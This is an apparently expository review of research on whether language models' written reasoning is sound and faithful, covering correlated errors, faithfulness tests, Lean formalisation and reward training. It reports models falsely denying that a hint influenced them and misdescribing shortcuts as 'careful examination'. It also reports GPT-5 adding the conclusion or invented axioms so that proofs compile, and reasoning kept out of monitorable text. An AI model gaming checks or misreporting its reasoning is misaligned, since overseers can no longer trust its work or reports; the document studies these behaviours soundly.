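Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, come closer to the practical question of whether to pick a checker from another family. They study false agreement, in which two models both accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate of false agreement is

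p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. The study tested 15 open models from five families, using a simple classifier called a probe to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of probe, the average correlation was 0.36 for pairs within a family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. False agreement was nearly the same, at 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another type of probe, it was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%).

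The formula shows why using a model from a different family helps so little. Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. Lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of false claims that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but halving both error rates reduces it to 4.2%. When one model is used to check another, its accuracy therefore matters more than its family.

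When one model grades another's answers, the grades can still be distorted if the same company made both models. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated this grading by marking an answer as correct whenever it matched the judge's own. The judges overrated models weaker than themselves because they accepted wrong answers that they had also given, and the effect was largest for models from the same company. The simulation compared only answers, and a judge that reads a derivation has more information to use.

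Few results cover logic itself. Phantom Recall allows a comparison within model families. GPT-4o failed on 57 of the 60 altered puzzles that o3 got wrong, compared with about 42 expected by chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed on 44 of the 62 that Gemini 2.5 Pro got wrong, compared with about 32 expected by chance. Thota and colleagues' questions provide limited evidence across families. ChatGPT and Gemini gave the same wrong answer to the question about AB, but Gemini alone failed on at least four others.

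Different model families clearly share many wrong answers on knowledge questions. For deduction, it is still unknown how often they fail on the same problems, let alone at the same step. The Gemini 3 Pro preview proved 96% of the problems in LogicGraph, so all the models can have failed together on at most 4%. The overlap among the weaker models could be anything from modest to nearly complete. Wu and colleagues ran all their models on the same 900 problems, and a count of which models failed on which problems would largely show how much their failures overlap.

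## Does the written derivation determine the answer?

A faulty step explains a wrong answer only if the model used that step to reach it. Checking the logic can't establish this, because a model can write a valid proof after its answer is already fixed, and an invalid step can produce an answer. If a model reverses "every wumpus is a tumpus", concludes that a tumpus called Bo must be a wumpus and answers "true" for that reason, its derivation is an accurate record of bad reasoning. A theorem prover would reject this derivation but accept a valid proof written after the answer was fixed, because it checks only whether the steps are valid, not whether the model used them.

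Whether the steps produced the answer is a question of cause and effect, so researchers change something and observe whether the answer changes.

### Four kinds of test

Later studies followed the approaches of two papers from 2023. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues added text to the prompt that suggested a particular answer. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), this significantly shifted the models' answers, but their derivations never mentioned the added text. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues cut the derivation short, corrupted it or paraphrased it, and checked whether the answer changed, as Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*.

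The table applies these tests to the problem of whether Alex, who is a wumpus and therefore a tumpus, is furry.

| Test | Change | Measurement | Result expected of a faithful derivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting the derivation short | Stop after "Alex is a tumpus" and ask for the answer at once | Whether the answer matches the one given after the full derivation | It often differs |
| Inserting a mistake | Replace "Every tumpus is furry" with "No tumpus is furry" and let the model continue | Whether the answer changes | It follows the mistake, unless the model corrects it |
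| Paraphrasing | Reword the steps but keep their meaning | Whether the answer changes | It stays the same |
| Planting a bias | Add "I think the answer is false" to the prompt | Whether the answer moves towards the hint and the derivation mentions it | If the answer moves, the derivation mentions the hint |

None of these results is conclusive. A model may be able to get an easy answer directly from the premises and still use its written steps when it has them, so if the answer stays the same after steps are cut, that doesn't prove the model wasn't using them. An unmentioned hint shows that the derivation is incomplete, but *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes that this makes it unfaithful. The hint might lead a model to check the suggested option first, and the written steps might then confirm it. This defence fails when a model falsely denies seeing a hint. *Can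 We Trust AI Explanations?* describes reasoning models that wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" although the hint had demonstrably affected their answers.

Hint tests are also narrow. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that they plant one known cue and measure one predefined behaviour. Its experiments found many other cases, including derivations that contained no false reason but left out important parts of the decision.

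### The same answer to opposite questions

Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unfaithful derivations without planting anything in the prompts. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", about properties such as location, length or release date. The correct answer is "yes" to one question in each pair and "no" to the other. Models from six developers answered every question ten times, reasoning step by step.

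In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the locations of the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, it reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and correctly answered "no". Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it argued that places so far apart are not south of one another in any meaningful sense, and again answered "no". Each derivation looks plausible on its own, but the two are inconsistent. Over 200 runs of each question, the model answered "no" to the first 99% of the time and to the second 63% of the time.

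A pair counts as unfaithful if it meets three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differs by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to questions of that type lean towards "yes" or "no" by at least five points.
- The question it does worse on is the one whose right answer goes against that lean.

The rates below come from the paper's 2026 revision.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
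|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 0.04% |

The lowest rates are less certain than they look. DeepSeek-R1's 0.37% is about 18 pairs, and Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that around 2% of their data, or nearly 100 pairs, is still ambiguous. Ambiguity alone could therefore explain every case at the bottom of the table. Claude had only two unfaithful pairs partly because it often gave no clear answer. With a small thinking budget, this happened at least once in ten tries on 27% of the questions. A much larger budget reduced this to 6.5% but slightly raised the unfaithful rate, because the model now gave made-up reasons for answers where it had previously given no answer.

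The higher rates are too large for ambiguity to explain, but faulty recall might explain them. Changing the order of two films in a question could change which release dates a model recalls, and it might then reason faithfully from the wrong dates. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but report evidence against it. In 18% of unfaithful pairs for the median model, the model kept the same facts and changed only the argument, as Gemini did with the river. They could also partly detect a model's lean towards "yes" or "no" in its internal activity before it had written any reasoning. However, 52% of unfaithful pairs for the median model showed only inconsistent facts, and faulty recall remains a reasonable explanation for those.

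The test also misses cases where a model remembers the right answer and constructs an argument for it afterwards, because the model answers both questions correctly and the pair counts as faithful. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore treat consistency as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. Models could reason backwards from an answer more often than the reported rates indicate.

### Illogical shortcuts in hard mathematics

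Their other experiment looked for plainly illogical steps in solutions with correct answers. They gave six models 215 problems from the Putnam competition, a difficult mathematics contest for undergraduates, and left out problems with easily guessed answers. A model judge flagged possible cases, and the researchers reviewed them.

One problem asks for which positive integers n there are positive integers a, b and c such that

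2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking turned off, found a solution for n = 1. It then tried one set of numbers for n = 2, which failed, and wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every n from 2 upwards. The answer, n = 1, is right, but a proof has to exclude all possible values of a, b and c for every n ≥ 2, and Claude's derivation contained neither of the two arguments needed to do this. For n ≥ 3, one can show that a, b and c would all have to be even. Halving them would give a smaller solution with the same property, and positive integers can't keep shrinking forever. The case n = 2 needs a separate argument.

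When the researchers showed Claude that step in a new conversation, it judged the step invalid. They argue that a faithful derivation would mean the model relied on reasoning it recognises as bad, so something else probably supplied the answer. This isn't decisive, because people also make leaps they would reject on rereading. The claim about a careful examination is better evidence. Either the model examined the constraints without writing down the examination or it never examined them, and in both cases the text misdescribes what happened.

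For each of the three developers, the thinking model took fewer shortcuts than its non-thinking counterpart, with an overall gap of about 17 percentage points. When a model had taken a shortcut on a problem, new attempts at that problem contained one 65% of the time, compared with a baseline of 19%. Memorised solutions don't fully explain the shortcuts, since they also appeared on the 2024 exam, which took place after the models' training data ended.

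### When a model recovers from a planted mistake

Inserting a mistake seems a more direct test, but the results are harder to interpret than they look. *Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) gave 13 models the opening steps of solutions to school arithmetic problems, with one result changed to a wrong number, and had them finish the solutions. In one problem, Mark has 14 buttons, receives 42 more and gives half of them away. The planted step put the total at 54 instead of 56, and GPT-4o-mini answered 27, half of 54. An answer that follows from the planted number is good evidence that the model used the text.

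Other models recovered from the planted error. In a problem where the planted step was 40 − 7 = 89, Gemini 3 Flash wrote that the 89 was a typo and used 33. Mistral Large wrote that it would correct any mistakes and also used 33, but never mentioned the 89.

| Model | Accuracy after correct steps | Accuracy after a planted mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95% | 39% |
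| GPT-4o-mini | 98% | 73% |
| GPT 5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 99% |

Suppose a model ignores the planted step in a share u of cases, and otherwise notices and corrects the mistake with probability c. It then recovers in a share

u + (1 − u)c

of cases. GPT 5.2 kept about 93% of its accuracy. We would see this if it ignored the step 93% of the time and never corrected anything, or if it took every step into account and corrected 93% of the mistakes. Accuracy alone can't distinguish indifference from error correction. By this test the weakest model in the table looks like the most faithful one, simply because it was worst at noticing mistakes.

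The text the model writes next can help tell the two apart. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata studied this, among other things, in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026). They edited the traces of nine open reasoning models at five points and let each model continue its own trace eight times. The seven kinds of edit included a paraphrase, random characters, a Wikipedia paragraph, a false mathematical fact and the opening of an unrelated trace. After most edits, most continuations still reached the right answer.

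In one problem, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives a result 12 less than nine times the number. (The number is 64, since 564 = 576 − 12.) When the researchers inserted a false rule about multiplying by nine, DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B continued, "Wait, no, that's not quite right." When they inserted a paragraph about slavery and the US Constitution, it wrote that this had nothing to do with two-digit numbers and returned to the problem. Expressions of doubt became more common after most edits and returned to their usual level within about five sentences.

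The inserted text clearly affected these models. But their answers may not have depended on the original steps, because a model that can solve a problem from scratch can start again. The study used only problems that every model had already solved, which makes starting again more likely. When the researchers had one model continue another's edited trace, the outcome depended mostly on which model finished it. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, succeeded on 65% of problems when it continued its own trace and 67% when it continued that of the much stronger QwQ-32B. QwQ-32B succeeded on 97% even when it continued the small model's trace.

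### Edits that still do damage

In mathematics, paraphrasing did the most harm, even though it kept the meaning of the steps. Sentences expressing doubt appeared about half as often as usual, and in seven of the nine models the traces became 22% to 62% shorter. Von Recum and colleagues suggest that rewording removed phrases such as "let me check" and that the models continued in the same confident style. In science and logic, inserted noise did more harm than paraphrasing.

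When the researchers inserted the start of an unrelated trace early on in logic problems and then added the word "Wait", the share of problems on which most continuations were right rose by about 20 percentage points. "Wait" is neither a premise nor an inference, so the text can affect the answer through features unrelated to whether its steps are valid.

Inserting a whole altered argument does even more harm. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) took correct explanations of competition mathematics problems, removed the sentences that gave away the answer, and changed the answer by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared. They then gave the explanation to the model as its opening step. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy was 94.8% after an unaltered explanation and 28.5% after an altered one. Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 71.4% and 37.0%, respectively.

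These drops overstate the harm to unaided reasoning, since an unaltered explanation gives the model most of the solution. Qwen3-8B, which wrote about 8,000 more tokens (short pieces of text) before answering, depended less on the explanation it was given than R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which wrote only about 1,000 more. Doing the work again may protect a model from a bad start, but two models are too few to establish that. Von Recum and colleagues' results probably differ from these partly because the researchers usually changed one step of an otherwise sound trace on a problem the model could already solve.

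### Can a reader recognise an unfaithful derivation?

Interventions mostly reveal tendencies over many problems, but a user usually wants to know whether to trust a single derivation. Shen and colleagues built FaithCoT-Bench to test detectors on single derivations. It contains 1,183 derivations from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on questions about logic (taken from LogiQA), mathematics, general facts and biology. Two experts labelled each derivation, discussed their disagreements and discarded cases they couldn't resolve.

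| | Judged faithful | Judged unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 605 | 185 |
| Wrong answer | 189 | 204 |

The experts judged 23% of the derivations with right answers to be unfaithful, compared with 52% of those with wrong answers. On LogiQA, the unfaithful share was 18% for easy questions and 38% for hard ones.

Shen and colleagues then tested eleven detectors against these labels. On the logic questions, the best detector was a model judge that read the whole derivation, with F1 scores from 55 to 78 depending on which model wrote the derivations. Intervention tests, including cutting the derivation short and adding mistakes, scored 19 to 53, while random guessing scored 25 to 37. On the full set, a detector that classified every derivation as unfaithful would score about 50.

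Shen and colleagues conclude that interventions work only if they change a step that matters causally. That may be true, but flawed labels are at least as likely to explain the interventions' low scores. The experts based their labels on visible signs, such as skipped steps, and a model judge can use the same signs. It can therefore match the experts' labels without detecting anything about the computation. Interventions test for a dependence that the experts could not observe. The low scores show that the interventions' results differ from the experts' labels, but the benchmark can't determine which are right.

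### Reasoning that models don't write down

Even if a model relies on every step it writes, it may do much of its reasoning outside the written derivation. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes faithfulness from coverage, which is whether the derivation contains all the reasoning the model needed for its answer.

Older models could leave little of their reasoning unwritten. Without a written derivation, GPT-4o did no better than chance on some of Ariyani and colleagues' three-step problems. Newer models can leave out more. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models reason better without a written derivation when their base models have lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain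 as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Pretraining aims to lower perplexity, so ordinary progress in pretraining should also increase how much reasoning models can leave unwritten.

OpenAI found that some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can also improve a model's control over what its derivation shows. Both abilities are imperfect proxies for how well people can monitor a model through its derivations, but together they suggest monitoring will become harder as models improve. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), draganover gathers more evidence for the link with perplexity and asks other developers to publish the same comparison.

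This concern already applies to a public model, OpenAI's Astra. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers believe the model does less of its reasoning in visible text. draganover cites a press report that Astra is a looped transformer, a design that runs the same layers repeatedly and so allows more computation before each piece of text.

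### Consequences for benchmarks that grade steps

None of this affects whether a proof is valid, but it matters to anyone who uses step scores to predict how a model will do on new problems. If the answers come from a shortcut, they will be wrong when the shortcut stops working, even if the earlier proofs looked good.

Unwritten reasoning can also make step scores too low or too high. A model loses marks for skipping steps if it makes three sound inferences internally and writes only the conclusion, but it gets full marks if it finds the answer some other way and then writes a tidy proof.

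A benchmark could reduce this uncertainty by also reporting accuracy without a written derivation at each proof depth. If a model does about as well without one, it probably doesn't need the steps on those problems, and the step score mainly measures how well it explains its answers. If it does much worse, writing the steps helps, though perhaps only by giving the model more computation. Planting false steps in the same problems would then help show whether the content of the steps matters, provided the benchmark counts how often the model's wrong answer is the one the false step implies.

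## Does writing a formal proof remove the problem?

A language model's derivation may not support its answer, so some methods use software to determine whether the conclusion follows, instead of grading ordinary-language steps afterwards. The model can translate a problem into formulas and let a solver find the answer, or it can write a formal proof that a checker accepts or rejects. Both methods guarantee that the conclusion follows from the formal premises, but not that those premises mean what the original text meant.

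### Letting a solver find the answer

*Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-4 translate each problem into a suitable formal language, such as first-order logic for FOLIO, and passed the result to a matching solver. The solver computes the answer, so the model can't give an answer that differs from the one it derived. On ProofWriter, GPT-4's accuracy was 80% with this method, compared with 68% with a written derivation.

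On PrOntoQA, however, accuracy fell from 99% to 83%. Every translation ran, but about one answer in six was wrong. The solver follows fixed rules, so the errors presumably came from the translations. Pan and colleagues also let the model repair translations that a solver couldn't run. On FOLIO, this raised the share that ran from 80% to 86%, but accuracy among the translations that ran stayed at about 80%. An error message can help a model fix a malformed formula, but not a well-formed one with the wrong meaning.

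*LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) used Prover9 and took a majority vote over ten translations of each problem. With this method, GPT-4 answered 98% of ProofWriter problems correctly, 26 percentage points more than with written derivations. On FOLIO, the two methods scored about the same but made different mistakes. When GPT-4 with Prover9 answered "true" or "false", it was right 93% of the time, compared with 81% for written derivations. But it correctly answered only 60% of the problems whose answer was "true" or "false", compared with 75% for written derivations.

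Lost information explains much of this pattern. In one problem, a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and Harry read *Walden*. The formulas didn't include the fact that Harry is a person, so Prover9 couldn't derive that he gained knowledge. In another problem, the translation used a single predicate, NaziGermanPolitician, for Heinrich Schmidt, so Prover9 could no longer derive that he was German. Removing a premise can't make new conclusions derivable, but it can block existing ones, so these errors turn "true" or "false" into "uncertain".

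### A valid proof of an unsupported claim

A file in the proof language Lean compiles if the checker accepts it. The wumpus problem could look like this:

```
axiom Creature : Type
axiom alex : Creature
axiom Wumpus : Creature → Prop
axiom Tumpus : Creature → Prop
axiom Furry : Creature → Prop

axiom p1 : ∀ x, Wumpus x → Tumpus x
axiom p2 : ∀ x, Tumpus x → Furry x
axiom p3 : Wumpus alex

theorem goal : Furry alex := p2 alex (p1 alex p3)
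```

Lean accepts every line marked "axiom" without proof. The first five set up the vocabulary, and the next three are the premises. The last line applies the first rule to Alex and then the second. Lean checks both applications and accepts the proof.

Now suppose the query is whether Alex is brown, which the premises don't settle. A model could add these lines:

```
axiom Brown : Creature → Prop
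axiom h : Brown alex

theorem goal2 : Brown alex := h
```

Lean also accepts this. The proof is valid because every statement entails itself, but the problem doesn't state h. If A stands for the formal axioms and t for the formal conclusion, a compiled proof shows that A ⊨ t. A reader wants to know whether P ⊨ C, where P and C are the premises and conclusion in English. That also requires P to justify every axiom in A, and t to mean the same as C. Lean can't check either condition because it doesn't receive the English text.

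### Do models exploit the gap?

In the experiment that exposed FOLIO's contradictory premises, Kim and colleagues looked for unfaithful translations that allow a proof a faithful one would not have allowed. They call this formalization gaming, regardless of intent. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 attempted 303 problems, 203 from FOLIO and 100 from Multi-LogiEval, three times under each set of instructions. If a file didn't compile, the model received the error messages and could revise it, with up to three attempts in all.

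In the one-pass design, the model wrote the axioms, theorem and proof together, under one of three sets of instructions:

- **Free:** The model chose its own answer.
- **Directed:** The model had to prove a specified answer or report failure. It received each problem twice, once to prove the statement and once to prove its negation.
- **Nudged:** The task was the same as in the directed version, but the prompt hinted that a literal translation might not be enough and gave no example of reporting failure.

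Between 87% and 99% of the files compiled, but a file that lists axioms and proves nothing also compiles. The prompt's worked example of an "uncertain" answer was such a file. With a free choice, GPT-5 gave a "true" or "false" answer in a compiled file for only about 56% of the FOLIO problems, although 66% have one of those labels.

Across the two models and benchmarks, 94% to 98% of these definite answers were correct. When the instructions asked for a proof of the wrong answer, the models mostly reported failure. After Kim and colleagues excluded the faulty FOLIO problems, only GPT-5 with nudging still proved both a statement and its negation, on four problems. On Multi-LogiEval this happened on three to eleven problems, depending on the model and instructions, but ambiguous questions and proofs of the wrong side explain many of these cases. Kim and colleagues found no evidence of systematic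 gaming in the one-pass design.

Asking a model to prove both a statement and its negation detects only some unfaithful translations. Suppose the model adds "all tumpuses are brown" to prove that Alex is brown, then reports that it cannot prove the negation. Only one attempt succeeds, so the pair looks consistent. Comparing the answer with the correct label, "uncertain", would expose this case, but an invented axiom that leads to the right answer would pass both checks. Kim and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 as a judge to look for such cases in a sample of correct answers.

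The judge also examined 124 wrong definite answers from the one-pass runs and considered the translation faithful in 95 of them. But if the translation is faithful and Lean accepts the proof, the conclusion follows from the premises and the answer should be right. So in each of the 95 cases, the label must be wrong, the English must be ambiguous, the reported answer must differ from what the model proved, or the judge must be mistaken.

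Some of the mistakes were certainly the judge's. When Kim and colleagues checked 50 of its verdicts by hand, they found six in which it had missed an error, and others in which it had flagged as wrong a formula equivalent to the correct one. In one of the missed errors, DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores. The model mentioned this interpretation in its reasoning trace and concluded "uncertain" there, but it answered "true", and the label was "false".

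The hint may have encouraged some gaming. The judge found unfaithful translations in 17 of 49 wrong answers from runs with the hint, compared with 12 of 75 from runs without it. These numbers are small, given that the models made thousands of attempts.

### Fixing the translation before the proof

In the two-stage design, the model first wrote the axioms and the theorem, with Lean's placeholder "sorry" for the proof. It then received this file and the original problem, and had to replace the placeholder without changing anything else. Nothing enforced that rule, but comparing the two files reveals any change.

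GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 runs, while DeepSeek-R1 changed its axioms in only two. The judge classified 105 of GPT-5's 107 cases, leaving out two that came from faulty problems.

| What GPT-5 added | Cases |
|---|---|
| The conclusion itself | 59 |
| General knowledge missing from the premises | 17 |
| An invented fact | 13 |
| An axiom that made the set contradictory | 12 |
| A mistranslation | 2 |
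| Nothing unfaithful | 2 |

GPT-5 added axioms on 88 problems, but on 73 of these it did so in only some runs. On those 73, runs with added axioms took 2.1 attempts on average, compared with 1.3 for runs without them, which suggests that GPT-5 tended to add axioms after a proof had failed.

DeepSeek-R1 did not change its axioms but still gave wrong definite answers. If Lean accepts a proof from unchanged axioms and the answer is wrong, the error is probably in the translation. The FOLIO problem about Olympic medals shows the contrast. It has no rule connecting medals won in Tokyo with medals won at the last summer Olympics.

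GPT-5 translated the premise as a claim about a place and the conclusion as a claim about an event. When it couldn't prove the conclusion, it added the conclusion as an axiom, but still answered "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 translated both sentences as the same claim about the event, even though it had written in its trace that this interpretation "would make the theorem trivial". It answered "true", which matched the label, so its answer counted as right and GPT-5's as wrong, although GPT-5's translation was more faithful. Comparing the files exposed GPT-5's extra axiom but couldn't expose DeepSeek-R1's mistranslation, which was there from the start and which the judge also missed.

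Separating the stages made the answers worse. Over three runs, GPT-5 gave 90 definite answers to FOLIO problems labelled "uncertain", compared with 13 in the free one-pass version. The design partly explains this, because a model that noticed an honest mistake in its translation had to either fail or break the rule against correcting it. A better test would let the model revise its translation and would record every change.

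Two models, both from 2025, are too few to show whether adding axioms is typical of GPT models or mistranslation is typical of DeepSeek's. A hint in a prompt is also a weaker incentive than training that rewards every proof that compiles.

### Proofs from premises the model can't change

If the premises are already formal, the model has nothing to mistranslate. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of Language Models With Formal Proofs* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2025) introduces ProofGrid, a benchmark whose problems are written as formulas. The prompt fully explains the small proof language. One problem is to derive "B or D" from "if A then B", "if not A then C" and "if C then D". If A is true, B follows. If A is false, C follows, and then D. In both cases, "B or D" is true.

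In the writing task, the model produces a whole proof. In the checking task, it decides whether a given proof is correct, and in the gap-filling task, it restores parts removed from a correct proof. A harder writing task uses problems such as graph colouring and allows bigger steps, provided each follows from at most five statements. Despite this limit, OpenAI's o3 sometimes attempted to prove the goal in a single step that cited dozens of premises.

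The table gives some of the 2025 results for propositional logic, in percent. About half the proofs in the checking task were correct, so guessing would score about 50.

| Model | Checking | Writing | Gap-filling | Harder writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86 | 62 | 85 | 40 |
| Grok-4 | 78 | 63 | 58 | 51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84 | 59 | 56 | 36 |
| o3 | 85 | 55 | 59 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 81 | 46 | 14 | 11 |
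| DeepSeek-R1 | 72 | 39 | 23 | 14 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 64 | 8 | 13 | 3 |

Arkoudas and Batzoglou also asked for proofs of formulas that can't be proved, and most of the reasoning models made up a proof. A sound checker will reject any such proof, because the model can't change the premises. In the Lean experiment, the models also wrote the premises, so a proof that relied on an invented premise could pass the checker.

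The 2026 version of the benchmark scores the basic writing task in two ways. A strict checker enforces every rule of the proof language, while a lenient one allows small slips, such as using the rule for the left half of "A and B" to get the right half. In the checking task, a model must now identify the first error in a faulty proof. The last column shows scores for filling a gap in a chain of equations. All scores are percentages.

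| Model | Writing, strict | Writing, lenient | Checking | Gap in equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93 | 99 | 92 | 41 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro preview | 92 | 99 | 94 | 82 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84 | 98 | 92 | 61 |
| GPT-5 | 62 | 92 | 86 | 49 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 21 | 60 | 73 | 15 |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 15 | 23 | 3 |

GPT-5 gains 30 points from the lenient checker, so a rejected proof is weak evidence of bad reasoning. On one problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro described a correct proof in English, but its formal version failed because the model misread how the formal language groups three statements joined by "and". Some failures do involve invalid reasoning, though. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that models often write an invalid inference in a proof but reject the same inference when they see it alone, much as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did with its Putnam shortcut.

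Long proofs with many gaps were still difficult for the models. On 50 proofs with a median length of 399 steps and a median of 45 gaps, GPT-5.4 scored 51%, GPT-5.2 35% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 25%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero and returned no meaningful completions for about half of them. These scores may soon rise. In late 2024, Arkoudas and Batzoglou worried that the basic writing task might be too hard, but the best models now almost solve it.

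*ProofGap* (2026) applies a similar test to steps from mathematical solutions written in ordinary language. For each step, it gives the model a formal goal and the formal statements available at that point, including the results of earlier steps. It therefore doesn't test whether the model can translate the steps or assemble a whole proof.

### Why success in mathematics carries over only in part

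Language models have had great success with computer-checked mathematics, and much of that skill should transfer to logical reasoning benchmarks. A model that can find a long proof in number theory can presumably also find one about made-up categories such as wumpuses. But the two tasks differ in where their definitions come from.

A Lean theorem about prime numbers normally takes its definition of "prime" from a shared library. Thousands of other results use the library's definitions, so people would soon notice a wrong one. Word problems have no such library. Only the model's axioms define the predicate for winning the most medals, and Kim and colleagues point out that there is no standard translation to compare it with.

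Added axioms are also much easier to catch in mathematics. Lean can list every axiom a proof depends on, and most mathematical proofs need only a few standard ones, so any others stand out. In a word problem, the premises are usually written as axioms too, so the list for "Alex is brown" would contain h, and someone would still have to check h against the English text.

Translation errors also occur in mathematics. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and an author who overlooks this may write a theorem that doesn't mean what they intended. But a reader who trusts the library has to check only the final statement and any new definitions, even if the proof runs to thousands of lines. For a short logic puzzle, checking the translation can take as much work as solving the problem.

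Pan and colleagues add that mathematical problems are often easier to translate because they mostly concern numbers, while other logic problems depend more on general knowledge. A field that keeps using the same concepts, such as tax law, could build its own library and have experts check each definition once, but the facts of every new case would still need translating.

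## Can training or search make derivations sounder?

A developer who wants sounder derivations in ordinary language can train the model to write better steps, or can reject bad steps as they are written, without changing the model. Both approaches need a checker to tell good steps from bad, and every such checker makes mistakes. When its scores rise, the cause may be better logic or just writing that the checker scores too highly.

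### What an answer-only reward reinforces

In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common way to train reasoning models, the model writes a group of derivations for the same problem, and each earns a reward R. Training makes a derivation more or less likely according to its advantage:

A = (R − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards

If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, three derivations in a group of four wumpus derivations each have an advantage of about +0.58: the complete proof, the proof with a harmless false step, and the derivation that stops short of fur. The fourth, the complete proof followed by the answer "false", has −1.73. Every word in a derivation gets the same advantage, so training makes the incomplete argument more likely and pushes hardest against a flawless proof because its last word is wrong. A right answer from flawed reasoning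 therefore gets a better signal than valid reasoning with a wrong answer, although *Rubric as Reward*, which proposes a reward with five separate criteria, describes the two signals as the same.

Training that rewards only the final answer can still favour sound reasoning overall. A guess between two labels is rewarded half the time, while a proof is rewarded nearly always, so over many problems training should reinforce proofs more. That advantage disappears when a shortcut gives the right answer as often as a proof does.

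Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-3B this way on 40 kinds of computer-generated task. They measured the causal importance and sufficiency of its derivations before and after training. Causal importance is how much the model's probability for its answer changes when the derivation is cut short. To measure sufficiency, they removed the answer from the derivation, asked GPT-4o-mini to supply it, once with the question and once without, and checked whether the two replies agreed.

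Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17. Both rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On tasks where both ended up low, a model trained to answer without a derivation improved about as much, so the written steps were probably unnecessary. But the sufficiency measure is much looser than entailment. Two matching wrong replies would pass, and a sound proof that cites "rule 3" without restating it could fail.

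*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) shows the gap between correct answers and sound reasoning on AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition. With more attempts, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on answers alone reached the correct answer at least once on more of the problems. The share it solved at least once with sound reasoning was much lower and levelled off at around 64 attempts.

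### Adding a reward for faithful steps

Pham and colleagues used GRPO to train three sizes of Qwen3 on the four question sets behind GRACE. One version of the reward depended on the answer and its format. The other also included the share of steps that a small Qwen3 classifier, trained on GRACE's model-generated labels, labeled faithful to the context. Two larger models then judged the results.

| Model | Reward | Answers, examinations | Answers, Wikipedia | Faithful steps, Qwen judge | Faithful steps, Gemma judge |
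|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | No training | 50.7 | 17.7 | 67.7 | 68.2 |
| 1.7B | Answers | 53.5 | 39.1 | 63.6 | 64.8 |
| 1.7B | Answers and steps | 56.0 | 40.1 | 74.6 | 74.1 |
| 4B | No training | 69.5 | 49.1 | 77.3 | 74.3 |
| 4B | Answers | 70.2 | 53.8 | 77.7 | 75.6 |
| 4B | Answers and steps | 72.3 | 55.2 | 78.7 | 76.2 |
| 8B | No training | 69.7 | 53.2 | 78.3 | 78.4 |
| 8B | Answers | 73.5 | 60.2 | 76.1 | 77.5 |
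| 8B | Answers and steps | 73.9 | 63.5 | 79.1 | 79.8 |

Adding the step reward raised both judges' faithfulness scores for all three models, including the two whose scores had fallen when only answers were rewarded. The improvement over answer-only training is large for the 1.7B model, but for the 4B model it is one point or less, which could easily be noise.

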